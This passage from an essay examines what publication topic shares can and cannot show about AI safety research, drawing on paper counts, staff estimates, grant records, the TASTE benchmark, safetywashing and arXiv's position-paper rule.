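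Strauss and colleagues compared AI companies' papers from 2020–2022 with those from 2023 to March 2025 and found a move towards alignment and testing. They divided credit by authorship, so a paper with four authors, two of them from OpenAI, counts as half an OpenAI paper. This reduces their 383 company papers to the equivalent of 255, and their 795 university papers to 438. The method avoids having to choose a lead organisation for each paper. However, the trend may largely reflect one company, since Google DeepMind wrote nearly two-thirds of the companies' generative AI papers by this measure.

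Strauss and colleagues say their results broadly confirm those of Delaney and colleagues. This agreement is weak evidence of a shift, because the earlier study covered only one period and Strauss and colleagues reused part of its dataset. The comparison of two periods by Strauss and colleagues is better evidence.

Companies have also changed how much of their published output concerns safety. *How Much of AI Labs' Research Is Safety?* (2026) used a language model to classify the titles of 59 OpenAI posts, 86 Anthropic posts and 233 DeepMind papers. Safety's share fell at Anthropic, rose at OpenAI and rose slightly at DeepMind. The author cautions that Anthropic's product teams may simply have become more vocal, and that blog posts are not equivalent to indexed papers. These trends affect how much each company contributes to the field, but they don't show which topics it studies.

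### A check from staff numbers

The 2025 estimate of staff at safety organisations supports the idea that most new papers came from elsewhere. Its fitted curve for technical staff grows by 21% a year, or about 46% over two years, while safety papers in the conference tracker rose more than sevenfold between 2023 and 2025. Even if the estimate misses many academics, as one critic argued, hiring at safety organisations could hardly account for that increase.

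The staff list also shows which subjects new organisations chose. Those founded in 2023 or later have about 40% of the technical staff.

| Category | Staff at organisations founded before 2023 | Staff at organisations founded since |
|---|---|---|
| Evaluations | 0 | 100 |
| Interpretability | 57 | 65 |
| Agent foundations and other theory | 11 | 1 |

The zero is partly an artefact of the count, which classes all 40 of Anthropic's people as interpretability staff and omits any evaluation teams at the older companies. New organisations also lean towards interpretability, so their arrival probably raised its share of dedicated safety staff.

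### How much the influx can explain

The influx explains most of the growth in papers and, since theorists' output hardly changed, nearly all of the fall in agent foundations' share.

A change in the mix of groups can't by itself explain why attacks, defences and alignment training rose from 18% to 60% of safety papers in Silva and Oduro's data. In the tracker, the weight of papers linked to safety organisations and funders fell by 40 percentage points between 2019 and 2026. If the same change in weight applied to Silva and Oduro's papers, a 42-point rise would require these topics' average share to be 105 points higher among the other papers than among the linked ones, which is impossible. The 2019 weight is uncertain, but even at 81%, the top of its 95% interval, the gap would have to be about 65 points. There is no sign of a gap that large. Human feedback, robustness, evaluations and unlearning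 (removing dangerous abilities from a model) made up 52 of the 80 company papers (65%) that Delaney and colleagues found, which is already higher than these topics' share at the conferences.

The mix of topics must therefore have changed within at least one of the two groups. Among outsiders, some of that change probably came from the robustness researchers who switched to language models. They were new to safety only if the field is defined narrowly.

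The evidence doesn't settle whether newcomers or established groups did more to lower interpretability's share of safety research. MATS cut interpretability from 44% to 23% of its own research, but it led only about 2% of the tracker's safety papers, so that cut would lower the overall share by less than half a percentage point. If every tracked organisation had cut interpretability by the same proportion, the overall share would have fallen by about five points, which is most of the seven-point drop in Silva and Oduro's data between 2021–2024 and 2025. But there is no evidence that the large AI companies cut interpretability that far, and the new organisations were hiring for it.

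## What can shares of publications not show?

A topic share describes published papers, but people often use it to infer other things, such as how much effort a topic receives, how much researchers care about it, or whether the work is useful. Each inference needs an extra assumption, and several of these assumptions are doubtful.

### From papers to effort

A topic's share of papers can differ from its share of research effort, because papers on different topics can take very different amounts of work. For *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026), the UK AI Security Institute tested three OpenAI models on its hardest simulated company network so far. The network had gone through a security design review and had no deliberately planted way in, so the models had to find their own. A team can also produce one paper by running an existing set of jailbreak prompts on a new chatbot,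 which takes far less work.

Measuring effort by staff or grants instead of papers can reverse the order of the topics. The table compares the conference tracker's paper counts with the 2025 estimate of staff at safety organisations and with the grants recorded in the genealogy of AI safety.

| Measure | Interpretability | Evaluations |
|---|---|---|
| Safety papers at three conferences, 2019–2026 | 657 (28%) | 55 (2%), dangerous capabilities only |
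| Technical safety staff, 2025 | 122 (20%) | 100 (17%) |
| Itemised grants with a known topic, to mid-2026 | $1.04 million (0.2%) | $96.7 million (14%) |

Interpretability is 12 times as large as evaluations by papers and about the same size by staff, but evaluations are 93 times as large as interpretability by grants. The exact ratios mean little, because the three measures cover different periods and define evaluations differently, and the staff estimate counts all 40 of its Anthropic researchers under interpretability. Still, a reader could not have inferred the staff or grant ratios from the paper counts.

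Researchers also publish some work late or not at all. Heikkilä and Morris reported in the *Financial Times* in April 2025 that Google DeepMind had introduced a six-month embargo on strategically important papers about generative AI. The annual Shallow Review can't make up for this because it uses only public information.

Withheld work changes topic shares only if researchers withhold a larger fraction of their work on some topics than on others, which seems likely. Details of a dangerous-capability test or a safeguard can help an attacker, and a new training method can help a competitor, but an account of how a small model does arithmetic carries little risk of either. Published shares therefore probably understate how much of AI companies' safety research is on evaluations, safeguards and alignment training, though by an unknown amount.

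### Comparing papers with grants

The genealogy's author concludes that scientific attention to interpretability runs about 37 times ahead of what its grants would predict. The calculation is:

Factor = papers on the topic ÷ (average papers per dollar across the field × grants to the topic)

A topic with a factor of 1 has as many papers per dollar as the field as a whole. The published chart shows the base-2 logarithm of the factor, so a topic with twice the expected number of papers scores 1 and one with half scores −1. Interpretability's factor of 36.9 gives a score of about 5.2.

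The genealogy's arXiv query for interpretability matched 1,223 papers from 2020 to 2025. If the author used roughly these papers, the field's average would be about 32 papers per million dollars in grants. At that rate, $1.04 million would correspond to only 33 papers, and interpretability would need about $38 million to reach 1,223.

The main weakness of the ratio is that it counts papers by anyone who posts to arXiv but only money from itemised safety grants. It leaves out what AI companies spend on interpretability research from their own budgets, and the salaries and general science funding that university researchers often rely on. If each of the 40 Anthropic researchers in the staff estimate cost $500,000 a year, an illustrative assumption, the company would spend $38 million on them in less than two years.

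Several sums in the genealogy's own records could also close the gap:

- Goodfire, an interpretability start-up, raised $50 million from investors. The author leaves out such investments because investors expect a return. Counting this one would cut interpretability's factor from 37 to about 0.75 if the field's average stayed the same.
- Field-building received $326.1 million, the most of any category. It includes fellowships, whose participants often work on interpretability. If an eighth of this money supported interpretability research, the factor would fall to about 1.
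- Open Philanthropy, long the field's main funder, gave about $304.5 million by its annual totals but only $176.8 million in grants that the author could itemise. The remainder has no recorded topic.

Complete accounts would include more money for other topics as well, which would lower the average number of papers per dollar and push interpretability's factor back up. The ratio therefore can't show whether interpretability is underfunded, only that safety funders have made few grants specifically for it.

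How the author sorted the grants matters just as much for evaluations, which appear close to the field's average. Most of the $96.7 million counted under evaluations is government money, including the whole five-year budget of Canada's AI safety institute. The author put the British government's £100 million for its own institute under field-building, though that institute also spends heavily on testing. Moving that money to evaluations would more than double the topic's funding and make the topic look short of papers.

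### From papers to priorities

Silva and Oduro found only 28 papers on control, scheming and deception, dangerous-capability evaluations, and biological risk. They conclude that research on catastrophic risk makes up 1.3% of safety research, which they find surprising because the field publicly justifies its work by citing such risks.

The conclusion assumes that researchers who worry about catastrophes work only on those four topics. But a person might study interpretability to catch a deceptive model, or scalable oversight to supervise a model more capable than its developers. Adding scalable oversight, monitoring, model organisms and agent foundations would raise the total from 28 papers to 199 (9%). Adding interpretability would raise it to 960 (44%). The true figure depends on why the researchers did the work, which a topic label doesn't record.

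Abstracts often omit the motive too. In the same data, 37% of safety abstracts describe no harm. Authors may also play down speculative risks to satisfy machine-learning conference reviewers. Silva and Oduro accept that their figures describe what researchers in each field choose to present. Their conclusion could be tested by reading the introductions of a random sample of interpretability papers or by asking the papers' authors.

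Company policies suggest different priorities than publication shares do. According to Silva and Oduro, the safety frameworks of leading AI developers converge on three dangers: weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks and loss of control. Biological weapons are among the risks that can oblige a company to act, yet only one of the 2,182 safety papers has biological risk as its main topic. The scarcity of papers is therefore poor evidence that nobody cares about the subject. But a promise in a framework doesn't show that research is being done, and the tests that companies run on their own models would be more informative than either the frameworks or the number of papers.

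### From papers to quality

Most of the growth in the conference tracker's counts has come from outside the established safety organisations, so its builders suggest improving the quality and relevance of research by people already interested in safety, instead of only trying to increase the number of papers. This may be good advice, but the counts alone don't support it, because they don't measure whether the new papers are worse or less relevant than the old ones.

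The builders wanted to score each paper's relevance to existential risk, but left the score out because language models judged relevance poorly and even people's judgements could contradict each other.

Baig, Joren and Benton (2026), in *TASTE*, measured how hard a similar task is by testing whether language models could predict which of two safety research proposals an experienced researcher would prefer. Claude Opus 4.6, an Anthropic model, wrote 135 proposals in response to 45 research questions. Ten safety researchers with six months to four years of experience scored the proposals from 1 to 5. Four of them scored each proposal, then discussed disagreements in pairs and revised their scores.

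At first the researchers barely agreed. Baig and colleagues compared each researcher's preferences with those of others who had scored the same proposals:

| Preferences compared | Agreement |
|---|---|
| All preferences, before discussion | 53% |
| Strongly confident preferences, after discussion | 68% |
| The 92 pairs in the final benchmark | 77% |

Tossing a coin would give 50%. They reached 77% only after limiting the pairs to those on which one researcher felt strongly confident and had scored the proposals at least two points apart. They estimated this figure from 85 of the pairs. A more direct comparison gave 83%, but another researcher had scored both proposals in only 50 pairs.

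Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 scored highest, at 60%, and the worst model scored about 41%. Each score is uncertain by about ten percentage points either way, so most of the models did no better than guessing.

Some of the errors had little to do with research judgement. Swapping the order of two proposals changed the models' stated probabilities by as much as 25 percentage points. The models also gave too much weight to how well a proposal answered its question, despite instructions not to. When Baig and colleagues removed the question, accuracy rose by 17 points on pairs of proposals that shared a question. Better prompts might therefore close part of the gap.

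The human scores have a weakness too. A reader commenting on the forum version of *TASTE* estimated that the researchers spent only about ten minutes on each proposal, and doubted that this was enough for a considered opinion. The schedule supports the estimate, since each researcher had 150 minutes, including discussion, for every 15 proposals. Some of the early disagreement came from misreading.

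A published paper is also easier to judge than a proposal, because it has results and other researchers can try to use them. *TASTE* therefore doesn't prove that nobody can rate published research, but it is a reason to distrust any topic share that a language model has weighted by quality. Sorting papers by subject seems much easier than judging their quality. When Silva and Oduro tested their first screen, which kept safety or ethics research, two language models made the same decision on 98% of papers.

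### From labels to substance

A paper can also be labelled safety research without making AI safer. In *Safetywashing*, Ren, Basart and colleagues (2024) examined whether safety benchmarks measure anything apart from general ability. They combined models' results on standard tests of knowledge and reasoning into one capability score, then checked how closely each safety benchmark correlated with it across dozens of models. Many correlated strongly, including a well-known test of truthfulness. A company could use such a benchmark to present an ordinary gain in ability as progress on safety, which Ren and colleagues call safetywashing.

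This matters for the paper counts because 94% of the safety papers in Silva and Oduro's study rely on automated metrics. Some of these papers may report improvements that larger models would have brought anyway. *Safetywashing* doesn't show how many, because it examined benchmarks, not the papers that use them.

There are good replies to the broader suspicion that such research is not really about safety. A model that produces fewer falsehoods is safer for some purposes, even if the improvement comes from broader knowledge. The correlation may also partly reflect safety training, since the companies with the most capable models can afford the most training of this kind. Many papers also compare the same model with and without a new method, which largely removes differences in general ability. The criticism is strongest when someone cites rising scores across generations of models as evidence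 that safety research is working.

Labels can also change with fashion. In 2025 the UK AI Safety Institute became the AI Security Institute, and its American counterpart became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. If researchers also drop "safety" from their abstracts, keyword counts for "AI safety" will fall even if the work continues. LLM classifiers are less affected because they apply a written definition, but they still depend on how researchers describe their work.

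Silva and Oduro's data may also show relabelling in the other direction, when safety was becoming more popular. Judging by the published shares, only about a quarter of the papers that passed their first screen in 2020 treated safety as more than a side note, compared with about four-fifths in 2025. Silva and Oduro take this to mean that safety research became more committed as it grew. But the share could also have risen because authors had begun putting safety in the first sentence of the abstract.

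Researchers could separate these explanations by deleting words such as "safety" and "alignment" from the abstracts and running the classifier again. If recent papers lost their safety label much more often than older ones, changes in wording would explain part of the growth. Researchers could also compare papers by the same authors from before and after 2023.

### From recent years to trends

The newest figures are the least reliable. Authors submitted their papers for ICLR 2026 in September 2025, seven months before the conference. The three conferences in the tracker accept only 20% to 30% of submissions, so many papers need more than one attempt and appear a year or more after their authors wrote them. A topic that researchers took up in the summer of 2026 will hardly appear in proceedings before 2027.

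The last year in a dataset is also often incomplete, as 2026 is in the tracker and the genealogy. Silva and Oduro collected papers from 2026 but excluded them because several conferences had not yet published their proceedings. Missing papers always lower the total, but they change a topic's share only if their mix of topics differs from that of the papers already counted.

Language models have also made papers quicker to write. Kusumegi, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Scientific production in the era of large language models*, found that researchers posted about a third more papers on arXiv once they appeared to be using a language model to write. The tools have improved greatly since the study period. If they speed up surveys and benchmark papers more than studies that need human participants, the mix of topics will change even if the same people spend the same time on each topic.

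arXiv has responded in a way that could affect counts of conceptual work. On 31 October 2025 it announced that its computer science section would normally accept review articles and position papers only after a journal or conference had peer-reviewed and accepted them. Review at a workshop is generally not enough. arXiv explained that it was receiving hundreds of review articles a month, and that language models had made papers without new results fast and easy to write.

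Much conceptual writing on safety consists of position papers. Under arXiv's October 2025 rule, these may reach the site months later than before, or never, so a fall in keyword counts after that date would not show that people had stopped writing them. The rule does not cover papers that prove new theorems. If arguments without mathematics became rarer on arXiv while papers with new theorems did not, the rule would be the most likely cause. Counts from conference proceedings avoid this problem, but they miss most conceptual work.

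### What shares are good for

Topic shares are cheap to produce, easy to check, and much easier to repeat than estimates of staff. The tracker's builders classified 55,794 papers with the help of a small grant, then released their code, prompts and labels. Anyone who thinks their definition of safety is too narrow can apply a broader one to the same papers.

Shares and the counts behind them can also prove an impression wrong. The number of conference papers on agent foundations has hardly changed, though people discuss the topic so rarely that a reader might think theorists had stopped publishing them. Interpretability has several times as many papers as in 2023, though a reader who heard that Google DeepMind had lost interest in sparse autoencoders might expect the field to be shrinking.

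Shares of publications are most persuasive when researchers decide beforehand what would count against their claim. Silva and Oduro expected research on racial harm to stay out of the venues where safety research appears, and said they would be wrong if such research rose alongside safety at the machine-learning and language conferences. The number of papers focused on race rose from 17 in 2020 to 69 in 2025, but they remained 5% to 7% of ethics research every year, and more than half appeared at the three ethics conferences. The data could have contradicted the prediction, though readers may still reject the theory behind it.

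| Claim | Do shares bear on it? | What other data would help |
|---|---|---|
| Safety is a growing part of AI research | Yes, for a fixed definition and set of venues | The same definition applied to preprints and other conferences |
| Theorists have stopped publishing | Only together with paper counts | Forum posts and authors' publication histories |
| Interpretability receives the most effort | Weakly | Staff time and computing budgets by topic |
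| Interpretability is underfunded | No | Company, university and investor spending by topic |
| Researchers neglect catastrophic risks | Weakly | Papers' introductions, interviews and unpublished company tests |
| Newer safety papers are less useful | No | Careful expert ratings, and whether others still use the methods years later |
| Authors are relabelling other work as safety | Not on their own | Classification with safety terms removed, and the same authors' earlier papers |
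| Researchers lost interest in a topic in 2026 | Not yet | Complete proceedings, and submissions by date |
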